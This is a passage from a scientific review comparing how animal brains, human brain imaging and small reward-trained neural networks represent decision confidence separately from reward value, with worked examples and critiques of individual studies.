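The behaviour may still measure confidence in both cases. The folded X is expected on the assumption that the animal can't tell how strong the evidence is apart from the percept itself. If it knew the strength on every trial, perhaps from the contrast or the time it took to decide, its average confidence in errors would rise from 0.50 with no evidence to 0.71 and 0.75 at the other two strengths in the earlier table. A signal without the folded X may therefore still be confidence that the animal calculated from more information.

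### Changing the evidence and the reward together

Lak and colleagues varied both evidence and reward in the same mice. Each mouse turned a wheel with its front paws to report which side a striped patch was on, and the contrast of the patch changed randomly between trials. A correct answer earned 2.4 microlitres of water on one side and 1.2 on the other, and a wrong answer earned none. The side with the larger reward switched without warning after 50 to 350 trials.

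The researchers modelled the mice's choices by multiplying two estimates for each side. One is the probability that the patch is on that side, which they call sensory confidence. The other is the side's "learned value". Only correct answers earn water, so this second estimate settles near the amount that a correct answer earns, and it is an estimate of reward magnitude in the terms used here. The product is the value of choosing the side:

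value = confidence × learned reward magnitude.

The simulated mouse picks the side with the higher value. Suppose the richer side offers 2 units of reward and the poorer side 1. If the mouse estimates a 40% chance that the patch is on the richer side, that side is worth 0.8 and the other 0.6, so the mouse chooses the richer side despite the evidence. At 30%, the values are 0.6 and 0.7, and it follows the evidence. The real mice similarly leaned toward the richer side when the patch was faint and mostly ignored the difference in reward when the patch was clear.

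After each outcome, the model adds a fraction of the prediction error, which depends on confidence, to the learned reward magnitude. If a correct answer earns 1 unit and the mouse expects 1 unit for being right, the error is 0.05 when its confidence was 0.95 and 0.45 when its confidence was 0.55, so the update is nine times as large on the less confident trial.

This explains why the mice were more likely to choose the same side again after a correct answer to a faint patch, but not after a correct answer to a clear one. The habit reduced the water they earned, because the next patch was equally likely to be on either side. It appeared even in sessions where both sides gave the same reward. Lak and colleagues also tested a model that assumed there were only two reward sizes and tracked switches between them. Confidence on the previous trial didn't affect that model's choices, so the model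 couldn't explain the habit.

The researchers then looked for the product in the activity of 1,566 neurons in six mice. The neurons were in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline at the front of the brain. Of these, 316 responded to events in the task, mostly around the time the mouse moved the wheel, and nearly all of the 316 responded similarly to left and right movements. On correct trials, their average activity rose with both the contrast of the patch and the size of the coming reward. On errors, it was lower and did not change significantly with contrast. The average response to the movement closely followed value in the model (R² = 0.88).

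In five other mice, Lak and colleagues measured the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which send signals widely through the brain and are known to play a role in learning from reward. When the patch appeared, this activity also followed the model's value (R² = 0.83). After the outcome, it followed the prediction error even more closely (R² = 0.97). A reward of the same size produced a bigger response after a faint patch than after a clear one, although the patch was no longer on the screen.

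Both groups of neurons carried the same combined quantity before the outcome, but changing their activity had different effects. The researchers used light to silence the prefrontal neurons for 450 milliseconds after the patch appeared. The mice chose just as well on that trial, but silencing throughout blocks of trials increased their bias toward the side that gave more reward. The model explains this if silencing lowers the predicted value. For example, if a mouse expects 1.2 units of reward and receives 2, the prediction error is 0.8. If silencing lowers the expectation to 0.8, the error becomes 1.2 and the mouse learns 50% more. Silencing the same neurons when the outcome arrived had no effect.

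Activating dopamine neurons when the patch appeared changed neither the current choice nor learning. Activating them at the outcome shifted later choices toward the side paired with the light, and suppressing them then shifted later choices away from it. The predicted value in the dopamine neurons therefore seems not to have influenced behaviour in this task.

These experiments give good evidence that a brain combines confidence with reward magnitude and uses the result for learning. The evidence that it multiplies them is weaker, because a weighted sum can again closely approximate the product. For the three average confidences for correct choices in the first table (0.75, 0.84 and 0.93), each paired with rewards of 1 and 2 units, the best weighted sum correlates with the product at above 0.99. Distinguishing the sum from the product would require a wider range of confidence, or a direct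 test of whether the effect of reward size grows in proportion to confidence.

The experiments also don't show where the brain represents the two inputs. The model stores learned reward magnitudes and computes confidence separately, but Lak and colleagues say they don't know where the brain stores learned values or makes the choice. Silencing the prefrontal cortex left the mice's visual sensitivity intact, so the information behind their choices can't depend on the combined signal there. That information could be two separate estimates or another combined signal elsewhere in the brain.

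Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022), in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, found a similar division in rats, where value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex were important for learning from an outcome but had little direct role in choosing. The task varied only the probability of reward, between 20% and 80%, so these signals could equally have represented expected success.

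### Neurons tuned to one quantity or several

If the brain estimates confidence and value separately, some neurons might respond to only one of them. Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, trained rats on a task that combined uncertain perception with differences in reward. They grouped neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex by how they responded, without assuming what the neurons might represent. The groups matched individual quantities in a model of the rats' choices, including confidence.

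Hirokawa and colleagues also found that one group of orbitofrontal neurons was distinguished by its projections to the striatum, a deeper region involved in choosing actions. These neurons carried a sustained signal of "integrated value" and, according to Medical Xpress' *Key mystery about how the brain produces cognition is finally understood* (2019), fired more when the expected reward was low. A brain that computed value and also kept confidence for other uses would need roughly this arrangement, with a combined value signal in one type of cell and confidence in others.

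Masset and colleagues (2020) found confidence signals in the rat orbitofrontal cortex that were shared across different senses and behaviours. These signals can't simply be responses to one kind of stimulus or preparation for one kind of action, so they are better candidates for a general estimate of confidence. But a general estimate of value could also be shared across senses and behaviours.

Researchers have varied the rewards given to monkeys to separate confidence from value. *Distinct involvements of the subthalamic nucleus subpopulations in reward-biased decision-making in monkeys* (2026) describes a moving-dots task in which a correct answer brings more juice for one direction than for the other. The colours of the targets show the monkey which direction has the larger reward, and that direction changes after about 55 trials. The monkey can therefore be confident in its answer when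 the reward is small and unsure when the reward is large.

*Neural Representations of Post-Decision Accuracy and Reward Expectation in the Caudate Nucleus* (2024) used this kind of task to compare signals about whether a decision was correct with signals about what reward would follow. The recordings came from the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, and the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps control eye movements. Individual neurons in both areas carried distinguishable signals for accuracy and reward. The monkeys occasionally used each kind of information to adjust their next decisions, and these adjustments were reliably related to activity in the caudate but not in the frontal eye field.

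This is the most direct evidence here that brains estimate the chance of being right separately from the coming reward. But the task only partly separated the two, because an answer that is more likely to be right also has a higher expected reward. The link to later decisions is only a correlation, not a double dissociation.

Many neurons in the monkey caudate nucleus respond to both visual evidence and reward. *The caudate nucleus contributes causally to decisions* (2020) reports this from recordings of 142 caudate neurons in two monkeys doing a task with unequal rewards. The researchers reasoned that if the caudate handled evidence and reward separately, each neuron would respond to only one of them.

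A population of neurons can represent confidence and reward magnitude separately even if each neuron responds to both. Suppose one neuron's firing rises with confidence plus reward magnitude, and another's rises with confidence minus reward magnitude. Adding their activity gives twice the confidence, and subtracting it gives twice the reward magnitude. If both neurons instead fired in proportion to value, no sum or difference would recover either quantity. *Linking neural population formatting to function* (2025) uses a simulation of neurons that respond to motion and reward to show that the responses of single neurons are not enough to determine whether the population keeps the two kinds of information separable.

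*Cognition and the single neuron* (Christensen, Ott and Kepecs, 2022) contrasts two seemingly incompatible approaches to the frontal cortex's varied responses. The disagreement over individual neurons has little bearing on whether confidence and value are separate, because a population of mixed neurons can carry estimates as separate as those of specialised neurons. Specialised neurons, like those described by Hirokawa and colleagues, would make confidence easy to read and to silence, whereas silencing a few cells in a mixed population will disturb both estimates.

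### Directions in a population of neurons

Recording many neurons at once lets researchers look for separate directions in brain activity, much as they do with probes in artificial networks. Zylberberg and Shadlen analysed simultaneous recordings of 54 to 203 neurons per session from the lateral intraparietal area of two monkeys. The monkeys judged moving dots and answered whenever they were ready. The researchers focused on neurons that fire when a monkey plans an eye movement to the target opposite the recorded side of the brain, and used their activity just before the eye movement to predict whether the choice would be correct.

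Given one correct and one wrong choice, a linear probe of these neurons' firing picked out the correct one 72% of the time. There was reason to expect it to fail, because their average firing reaches about the same level before every such choice, easy or hard. But individual neurons differed. Some still fired more after strong motion, others fired more after long decisions, and a third set ended near the common level. Strong motion and quick decisions both make a correct answer more likely, so the first two sets together carried nearly all the available information about accuracy.

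A second linear probe predicted which target the monkey would choose. The weights of the two probes had an average absolute cosine of 0.25, close to the average of about 0.26 for random directions in a population of ten neurons, so the probes' performance is more informative than the angle between them. The choice probe identified the monkey's choice very well but picked out the correct answer in a pair only 57% of the time, not far above chance.

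Confidence therefore has a different direction from the choice. Zylberberg and Shadlen say they can't separate confidence from expected reward, because every correct choice earned the same amount. The monkeys also had no way to report their confidence, so the recordings don't show that the monkeys used this information.

*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which probability and reward magnitude varied separately. Six monkeys saw two offers, one on the left and one on the right, a second apart. Each offer combined a medium or large amount of juice (0.165 or 0.240 millilitres) with a probability of receiving it, between 0 and 100%. The researchers analysed 929 neurons across five brain areas involved in reward.

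They found that the values of the left and right offers lay in "semi-orthogonal" subspaces, meaning sets of directions that partly overlap. This separates two values from each other, not value from confidence. Any brain comparing options needs some such separation, because if value always raised activity along the same direction, a good offer on the left and a poor one on the right would be indistinguishable from the reverse. Completely separate directions would also prevent this confusion, but what the monkey learned about offers on one side would not carry over to the other.

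Partial overlap gives some of each benefit. In most of the areas, the two directions overlapped more than unrelated directions would, but less than two noisy measurements of the same direction would. A probe trained to tell high from low values on the left also did better than chance on the right. Once the second offer appeared, its value and the remembered value of the first offer lay along perpendicular directions.

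Johnston and colleagues used a model fitted to the monkeys' choices to combine each offer's probability and amount of juice into a single subjective value before looking for directions in neural activity, so the directions they found can't show whether the neurons also represented probability and amount separately. The task is well suited to testing this because the experimenters drew both quantities at random for every offer, so offers with nearly equal value but different probabilities and amounts can be compared.

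## Brain imaging of confidence and value in people

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that lag it by several seconds. Many fMRI studies have found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, rises with how much people value what they are offered. Others have found that it also rises with people's confidence in their decisions. Researchers disagree about whether the vmPFC blends value and confidence into one signal or represents them at different times or in different places.

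The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, or voxels, often about 3 mm wide. Researchers work out how value and confidence changed from trial to trial, predict the blood response each would produce, and find the weighted sum of these predictions that best matches the activity in each voxel. A positive weight for value means activity rose with value when confidence stayed the same. If value and confidence mostly rose and fell together, few trials help separate their effects.

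In most of these studies, "value" means subjective value, which is how much a person wants something, as inferred from their choices, ratings or bids. "Confidence" means decision confidence, or how sure a person is about a choice, which may have little to do with the probability of success. For example, a person can be certain about accepting a bet on a coin toss while expecting only a 50% chance of winning.

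### The case for a blended signal

Lebreton, Abitbol and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic integration of confidence in the brain valuation signal*, proposed that the vmPFC adds confidence to value even when nobody has asked for a confidence rating. People tend to be surer of their opinion of things they love or hate than of things that leave them indifferent, so Lebreton and colleagues estimated confidence as the square of value. Activity in the vmPFC followed both quantities, roughly as

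activity = a × value + b × value²,

where a and b are positive. If this were the brain's only signal, it would lose information. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, an item with a value of −2 and an item with a value of 0 both give an activity of 0, so the signal could not distinguish something a person hates from something neutral.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Guest and Love (2020), in *Subjective value and decision entropy are jointly encoded by aligned gradients*, looked for the same combination across the whole brain. They analysed scans of 104 people who accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning one amount or losing another. From each person's choices, they estimated the subjective value of every gamble and the probability, p, that the person would accept it. They measured certainty about the decision as

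p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is −1 when the person is equally likely to accept or reject, −0.47 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and close to 0 when the decision is nearly certain.

Activity in the vmPFC rose with both value and certainty. Activity higher up on the inner surface of the frontal lobes fell with both, and the pattern changed gradually between the two areas. The weights for value and certainty correlated at 0.82 across the voxels of the frontal medial cortex, which includes the vmPFC. Certainty had a stronger effect than value in the vmPFC, and the researchers found no region where the positive effect of value was significantly larger. They suggest that the brain arranges both signals along one axis, according to how desirable a decision is overall.

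The correlation of 0.82 is limited evidence that the signals are blended. The researchers blurred the scans with a 5 mm filter, as is common, and averaged the maps across people, so neighbouring voxels share much of their data and are not independent observations. The pattern also had exceptions, including areas on the sides of the brain where activity fell as value increased but rose with certainty. The two maps could also match if separate neurons respond to value and confidence, because the same voxels might contain both kinds.

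### When confidence is calculated from value

Both studies calculated confidence from value, so the two are related by construction, but the strength of the relation depends on the offers. Suppose confidence is the square of value. If five offers have values of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the correlation between confidence and value is zero. If the values are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is 0.86, and if they are 1 to 5, it is 0.98. For someone who likes nearly everything on offer, this measure of confidence is therefore almost the same as value. In the gambling data, the correlation between value and certainty averaged only 0.16, but its standard deviation across people was 0.57, so many individuals had a strong positive or negative correlation.

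Choosing offers that bring the correlation to zero does not fully solve the problem, because neurons may not respond linearly to value. Suppose some neurons respond only to good offers, in proportion to their value. For offers from −2 to 2, their activity would be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting weighted sum of value and squared value has weights of 0.5 and 0.21, so the analysis would detect "confidence" in neurons that respond only to value.

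Voxels make this worse because each one averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The table also includes a second, equally large group of neurons that respond only to bad offers.

| Value of the offer | Squared value | Neurons for good offers | Neurons for bad offers | Average in the voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
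| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The average correlates at 0.96 with squared value and not at all with value itself. A researcher would conclude that the voxel represents confidence, although none of its neurons do.

Averaging can also hide a quantity that neurons represent. In the earlier example, one neuron fires with confidence plus reward magnitude and the other with confidence minus reward magnitude, so their average reflects only confidence. The signal from a voxel full of such pairs would not vary with reward magnitude.

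Electrodes inside the brain record electrical activity directly, without the delay of blood-flow measurements. *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system*, from the Paris Brain Institute, reports such recordings from 36 people with epilepsy. Fast electrical activity rose with subjective value in regions including the vmPFC. The researchers could decode both a linear signal, which they interpret as value, and a quadratic (U-shaped) one, which they interpret as confidence. The U-shaped response is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of blood flow. But each electrode picks up many neurons at once, and the quadratic measure has the same weakness as before.

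### Value first and confidence later

Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, separated the time when people consider an offer from when they commit to a decision. They scanned 28 people who could accept or reject sums of up to $1.50, each paired with an electric shock of a given intensity. Each person saw an offer for about 4.5 seconds before the screen showed which button meant "accept" and which meant "reject". The researchers estimated subjective value from the person's choices and squared it to estimate confidence.

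While people considered the offer, vmPFC activity rose with value and showed no effect of confidence. Once they could respond, activity rose with confidence and showed no significant effect of value. The value signal appeared about three seconds after the offer and lasted about seven seconds. The confidence signal appeared at about ten seconds and peaked at around thirteen. Some voxels switched from tracking value to tracking confidence, so the vmPFC cannot always add the two in the same proportions.

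Rejected offers are the most useful for distinguishing confidence from value, because the lowest-value offers are the easiest to reject confidently. When people committed to a decision, parts of the vmPFC were more active for confident rejections than for hesitant ones. A signal that simply rose with value would be weaker for confident rejections, and neurons that responded only to good offers would show no difference.

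This test doesn't rule out other explanations. The mixed voxel in the table would pass it, and so would a signal for the difference in value between the option a person chose and the one they rejected. If rejecting an offer is worth 0, that difference is 2 both for accepting an offer worth 2 and for rejecting an offer worth −2. People also made confident decisions faster, and the researchers' model of brain activity had no separate term for decision speed.

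Value and confidence were also only partly separated statistically. On average, they shared 42% of their variance (a correlation of about 0.65), partly because people accepted more offers than they rejected. Shapiro and Grafton judged this overlap low enough for their analysis, but they acknowledge that a weak value signal may have continued after the buttons appeared.

### Different regions for value and confidence

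If people report how confident they are, researchers don't have to calculate confidence from value. In *Confidence in value-based choice*, De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013) scanned 20 hungry people as they chose between pairs of snacks and rated their confidence in each choice. Afterwards, participants bid for every snack, which gave the researchers a separate measure of value. The gap between the bids for the two snacks explained only 17.7% of the variation in confidence, so people often had different levels of confidence in choices with the same gap.

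The researchers removed from the confidence ratings whatever the gap in value could predict, then tested whether the remainder still predicted brain activity. Both the gap in value and the remaining confidence predicted activity in the vmPFC. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain and further to the side, followed confidence but not the gap in value. The connection between the two regions was stronger in people whose confidence ratings better distinguished their accurate choices from their inaccurate ones. De Martino and colleagues suggest that confidence arises in the vmPFC as it compares the options, and that the rostrolateral region makes this confidence available for people to report.

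This is good evidence that the rostrolateral region does more than repeat the comparison of values, but weaker evidence that it doesn't represent value, because the gap in value between two snacks doesn't measure how good they are. Two snacks that a person loves equally have the same gap as two that the person dislikes equally. The bids may also have been imprecise, so some of the "extra" confidence signal in the vmPFC could reflect differences in value that the bids didn't capture. De Martino and colleagues interpret confidence and the gap in value as two expressions of one underlying decision variable, not as independent signals in the vmPFC.

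In one task from Clairis and Pessiglione (2022), *Value, confidence, deliberation*, people chose between two rewards or two unpleasant efforts that they had already rated. The pairs varied separately in their average rating and in the gap between the two ratings. For example, two rewards each rated 80 have the same average as rewards rated 90 and 70, but the second choice is easier. In the other two tasks, people rated single items or decided whether a reward was worth an effort. Across all three tasks, activity in the vmPFC followed value, activity in a region above it followed confidence, and activity in a region higher still followed how long people deliberated.

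This study has the strongest design of those that calculate confidence, but its formula gives odd results in the yes-or-no task. Confidence in that task is the squared difference between the probability of accepting the current offer and the person's average acceptance rate. For someone who accepts 80% of offers, an offer with a 50% chance of acceptance gets a confidence of 0.09, while an offer the person is certain to accept gets only 0.04. The measure works better when people choose each side about half the time.

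The studies also differ on where confidence and value are represented within the medial prefrontal cortex. Clairis and Pessiglione found confidence above value, while Shapiro and Grafton found their strongest confidence effects lower and further back than their strongest value effects. Differences between the tasks might explain this, but the evidence so far does not show that confidence has a fixed place of its own in this region.

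### Gains, losses and rated confidence

Varying the stakes can separate value from confidence more directly. In *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) had people decide which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. Several seconds after the choice, a coloured frame showed whether the person could win 100 points for being right, lose 100 points for being wrong, or had nothing at stake. The person then rated the probability that the choice was correct. The stakes could not affect accuracy because they appeared after the choice. But ratings were about 1.6 percentage points higher on average for a possible win than for a possible loss.

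The table shows how value should change with confidence and how strongly, on average, confidence was related to vmPFC activity in the 30 people whose scans the researchers analysed.

| Stakes | Value at 60% confidence | Value at 90% confidence | Relation before the stakes appeared | Relation after the stakes appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win 100 if right | 60 | 90 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
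| Lose 100 if wrong | −40 | −10 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

A confidence signal should rise with confidence equally whether people can win, can lose, or have nothing at stake. A value signal should rise with confidence equally for possible wins and losses, but stay flat when nothing is at stake. Before the stakes appeared, vmPFC activity fit the pattern of a confidence signal. Afterwards, it rose with confidence only when people could win, which matches neither prediction.

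At first, the researchers thought the vmPFC was combining confidence and stakes into value, because value fitted its activity better than confidence or stakes alone. A closer analysis shows that value fitted better because it correctly predicts the activity for two of the three stakes, though not for losses. Without the loss trials, the experiment would have seemed to provide good evidence that the vmPFC combines confidence and stakes.

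Hoven and colleagues conclude that the prospect of losing, or of having nothing to gain, disrupts the confidence signal. They suggest that the signal may appear mainly when confidence matters to a person's goals. This could explain the trials with nothing at stake, but it is harder to see why the signal would disappear when people were trying to avoid a loss. The difference between win trials and those with nothing at stake was borderline (p = 0.053), although the difference between win and loss trials was clearer (p = 0.004).

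The researchers found no region whose activity followed confidence when people could lose. But people's confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well under all three stakes, so their brains must still have had information about confidence in a form the analysis did not detect.

In *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning*, Ting, Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2023) had people learn by trial and error which symbol in each of several pairs was better. Some pairs led to gains of €1 or €0.10, and others to losses of the same amounts. The better symbol gave the better outcome 75% of the time. People learned equally well from gains and losses, but were more confident when they could gain.

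In the 38 people whose scans the researchers analysed, vmPFC activity rose with confidence while people looked at the symbols, about as strongly for losses as for gains. The prospect of a loss therefore does not always remove the confidence signal. Timing may explain why Hoven and colleagues' results differed, since in their study the signal disappeared only after people had chosen and learned the stakes.

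Activity in the vmPFC was also higher overall for gains than for losses. Ting and colleagues take this as a sign that the activity partly reflects people's extra confidence about gains, but value would produce the same difference, since the better symbol is worth about €0.78 on average in a gain pair and about −€0.33 in a loss pair. The differences in activity and confidence were both larger when people saw only the outcome of the symbol they had chosen. This is better evidence that confidence plays a part, though the effect on activity was also borderline (p = 0.053).

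The researchers then compared confidence with the value of the chosen symbol, which they estimated by fitting a learning model to people's choices. They looked at parts of the vmPFC that they or earlier researchers had identified as following value, a selection that should have favoured value. Confidence still had a clear effect there, while the effect of value was significantly smaller and not itself significant. However, a formal comparison of models with value, confidence or both was inconclusive.

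Ting and colleagues consider the explanation that the vmPFC represents only value and their model estimates it poorly. Suppose the model's estimate has a correlation of 0.6 with the value in a person's brain, and the person's confidence rating has a correlation of 0.7 with it, because people are more confident when they choose something they value. Even then, if the errors in the two measures are unrelated, the analysis would give the rating a weight of 0.54 and the estimate a weight of 0.37. The researchers' model of the ratings does include the value of the chosen symbol as a source of confidence. They tried to rule this explanation out by showing that their models predict choices and ratings well. They also suggest that the vmPFC may represent both value and confidence, or that asking for confidence on every trial may change how people evaluate the options.

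### Which kind of confidence the scans measure

*Confidence phenotypes*, a preprint that eLife published with reviews in 2026, found that people's ratings of decision confidence seem to draw partly on value confidence (how precisely they know what the options are worth). It reports behavioural experiments and no brain imaging. Ratings of value confidence followed the precision that an ideal statistical learner would have. This held even when some options gave more variable rewards than others, which a simple count of past rewards could not explain. The probability of being correct predicted ratings of decision confidence well after correct choices but less well after errors.

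One reviewer called the evidence about value confidence strong, but all three had reservations about how value confidence contributes to decision confidence. The preprint's model infers value confidence from the same experiments in which people rated their choices. Another reviewer wanted a direct test that measured both kinds of confidence in the same people and task, and noted that the data did not clearly distinguish some of the competing models. The third considered the word "phenotypes" an overstatement because people varied continuously rather than falling into distinct types.

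If the preprint is right, brain activity that follows ratings of decision confidence might partly be following value confidence. De Martino and colleagues had the data to begin testing this, because participants also rated their confidence in each bid. Confidence in the choice was more useful than confidence in the bids for predicting which snack people picked. But the main analysis of brain activity included only confidence in the choice, so it can't show which kind of confidence vmPFC activity followed.

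## Small networks trained with reward on laboratory tasks

Several groups have trained small networks, often with only 100 to 256 units in the part that produces the decision, on tasks that neuroscientists give to monkeys. Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, but only a tiny share of the neurons in an animal's brain. They can also silence any unit precisely and train many copies from different random starting points to see whether they reach the same solution. They control the strength of the evidence and the size of the reward for each outcome.

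### One network to act and one to predict reward

In *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, Song, Yang and Wang (2017) trained two recurrent networks together. In a recurrent network, activity at each moment feeds into activity at the next, which allows evidence to accumulate. The decision network received the stimulus and assigned a probability to each possible action. The value network used the decision network's activity and past actions to predict how much reward was still to come. Each network usually had 100 units.

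The value network served as the critic. Hennequin (2017), in *Neural networks subtract and conquer*, a commentary on this work, gives the decision network's learning rule in a simple form:

change in a connection = α × E × (R − b).

Here R is the reward, b is the value network's prediction, and α sets the size of the change. E measures how much a small change in the connection would have affected the action the network took. The last term, R − b, is the prediction error, and the value network learns by minimizing its square.

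In the simplest task, the decision network received two noisy signals, one for leftward motion and one for rightward motion. It had to wait for a cue and then choose a direction. The reward was 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong choice, and −1 for responding before the cue. Before the motion began, the value network predicted roughly the average reward on every trial. As evidence arrived, it predicted more reward for strong motion than for weak motion. The direction of the motion made little difference to its predictions.

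The value network was therefore computing something like the absolute value of the accumulated evidence. Suppose the evidence x is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion. If x is one standard deviation from zero in either direction, the network has an 84% chance of being right, so the predicted reward should be 0.84. Multiplying x by a fixed weight can't produce this result, because the product would have opposite signs for rightward and leftward motion.

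Part of this computation may happen in the decision network. Its units can't have negative activity, so one unit might become active only for rightward evidence and another only for leftward evidence. Their activities would be 2 and 0 when x is 2, and 0 and 2 when x is −2, so adding them gives the absolute value of x in both cases. Song and colleagues found that, in some of the simpler tasks, a weighted sum of the decision network's activity and chosen actions could replace the value network, and training took only slightly longer. In those tasks, the decision network therefore already contained confidence in an easily readable form.

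### Betting without the value network

Song and colleagues also trained a decision network on the sure-bet task that Kiani and Shadlen had given to monkeys, with a sure reward worth 0.7 times as much as a correct answer. Like the monkeys, the network chose the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, and it was more accurate when it declined the sure reward than when it wasn't offered one. An example unit had intermediate activity before the network chose the sure reward.

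Training with reward was useful here because the best bet depends on the evidence the network has accumulated on that trial. Training it with correct answers would have required the experimenters to work out the right bet themselves. With reward, the network learned to bet according to its own chance of being right.

The decision network placed these bets without any input from the value network, so the signal that controlled them must have been in the decision network. That signal could have been either confidence or the value of answering, because the rewards for correct answers and sure bets never changed.

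When trained without the value network, the decision network sometimes learned, but much less reliably. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the decision network has a 95% chance of success on easy trials and a 55% chance on hard ones. If training always subtracts 0.75 from the reward, a correct answer gives a learning signal of 0.25 on both. If it subtracts the value network's predicted reward instead, the signal is 0.05 on the easy trial and 0.45 on the hard one. Removing the predictable part of the reward makes it easier to learn which actions helped.

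A perfect value network could stop the decision network from learning which action is better, because it receives the action that the decision network has just taken. Suppose choosing left earns 0.3 on average and choosing right earns 0.7. If the value network predicts both numbers correctly, the average prediction error is zero for each action, so the errors do not train the decision network to choose right. Song and colleagues recognised this risk but did not encounter it in their simulations.

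Song and colleagues suggest that the orbitofrontal cortex might play a similar role in animals, guiding learning without being needed to perform a task the animal already knows. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats drive learning more than choice. Song and colleagues also consider their model consistent with evidence that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex impairs reports of confidence but not the accuracy of decisions. However, their sure-bet network wouldn't reproduce that result, because its bets don't depend on the value network. The model would need a connection from the value network to the action that reports confidence.

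### Choosing between different amounts

In another task, Song and colleagues had networks choose between different amounts of two juices, A and B. The input showed the type and amount of each juice, but the networks had to learn from reward how much each type was worth. When one unit of A was worth 2.2 units of B, the network chose as if it were worth 2.0. When one unit of A was worth 4.1 units of B, the network chose as if it were worth 4.0.

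About 60% of the active units in the value network followed the value of one of the offers, 20% followed the value of the chosen offer, and 20% followed only the choice. Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex show similar types of response. Song and colleagues built the value network as a separate network but did not assign these roles to its units. They trained it to output only a single prediction of reward.

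The juice task varied the magnitude of the reward but not its probability, since the network always received the juice it chose. The motion task did the opposite. Song and colleagues trained different networks on the two tasks, so the experiments can't show whether one network would represent the two quantities separately.

### One variable for choice and confidence

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, used a network with two outputs, an actor and a critic, that shared most of the computation. The network processed an image of a striped patch tilted five degrees left or right, and both outputs read the same layer of 100 units. The actor chose left, right or a sure reward, and the critic predicted the reward. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one earned 0. The sure reward started at 0.5 and followed the network's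 recent accuracy, up to a maximum of 0.75, so that the network would not learn to choose it on every trial before it could do the task.

The researchers compared faint patches with little noise to bold patches with more noise, choosing the images so that the networks were equally accurate on both. The networks opted out less often on the bold, noisy patches, as if they were more confident about them. People and animals show the same bias, which some researchers have taken as evidence that choice and confidence depend on different internal variables.

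To test this idea, Webb and colleagues mainly analysed networks trained with correct answers instead of reward. These networks distinguished two handwritten digits and predicted whether their own answer was correct. More than 97% of the variation in the last shared layer lay along two directions. Activity along the first direction almost perfectly predicted the choice output (R² = 0.99), and activity along the second predicted confidence (R² = 0.90). But activity along the second direction was close to the absolute value of activity along the first (R² = 0.86).

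A single variable could therefore provide both the choice and the confidence. Its sign indicates which digit the network chose, and its distance from zero indicates the network's confidence. Webb and colleagues report the same pattern in the reward-trained networks.

This is another reason to treat perpendicular directions as weak evidence for separate variables. A variable can be uncorrelated with its own absolute value or square, even though it completely determines both. The statistical method Webb and colleagues used also looks for perpendicular directions, so finding them doesn't show that the network computes two independent quantities.

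In a reward-trained network, the activity of the whole layer fitted a single variable, and some units responded to both choice and confidence. But one unit explained 83% of the variation in the choice output and only 0.4% of the variation in the opt-out output, while another explained 16% and 87%, respectively. Examining only those two units could give the equally misleading impression that choice and confidence were separate.

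The bias toward bold images depended on the training data. In the digit networks, it was about five times as large when only contrast varied during training, and it reversed when only noise varied. The networks had learned whichever image features predicted their accuracy, so the bias did not require a second decision variable.

Webb and colleagues also simulated damage to the visual system by reducing activity in the first layer to 1% of normal. The digit networks still made many correct choices, but their confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An intervention can therefore disrupt confidence much more than choice even when both depend on one variable.

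Every correct answer earned the same reward, so these results are evidence about whether the networks represent choice and confidence separately, but not about whether they represent confidence and value separately.

### Confidence without reward maximization

Zhang, Cheng and Yang (2020), in *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making*, trained a network with 128 recurrent units to predict the next event in a sequence that included stimuli, actions and rewards. The network had no critic, and its training did not directly maximize reward.

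In the sure-bet task, this network nevertheless behaved much like the monkeys and Song and colleagues' network. About 89 of its units distinguished between the two directions it could choose, and their average activity was intermediate before it chose the sure bet.

In another task, a series of shapes provided evidence about whether a reward was on the left or right. On average, 63 units followed the evidence for one side over the other, and 93 followed its absolute strength. The second signal resembles confidence, but it may instead have helped the network predict when the next response would occur. The choices in the training sequences came from a model that responded as soon as the absolute strength of the evidence reached a threshold.

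This network also shows a double dissociation, although between the timing and direction of a response rather than between confidence and value. Zhang and colleagues identified some units whose connections favoured responding over waiting, and others whose connections favoured one direction over the other. Cutting the output connections of the first group delayed responses without reducing accuracy, while cutting those of the second group biased choices toward one side without changing response times.

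The result is less surprising because the researchers used the same connections to select the units and to silence them. But a similar procedure could test whether confidence is separate from value. Researchers could select units by their activity on one set of trials, silence them on another, and measure the effects on bets and on choices between rewards of different sizes.

### Reading confidence from a critic

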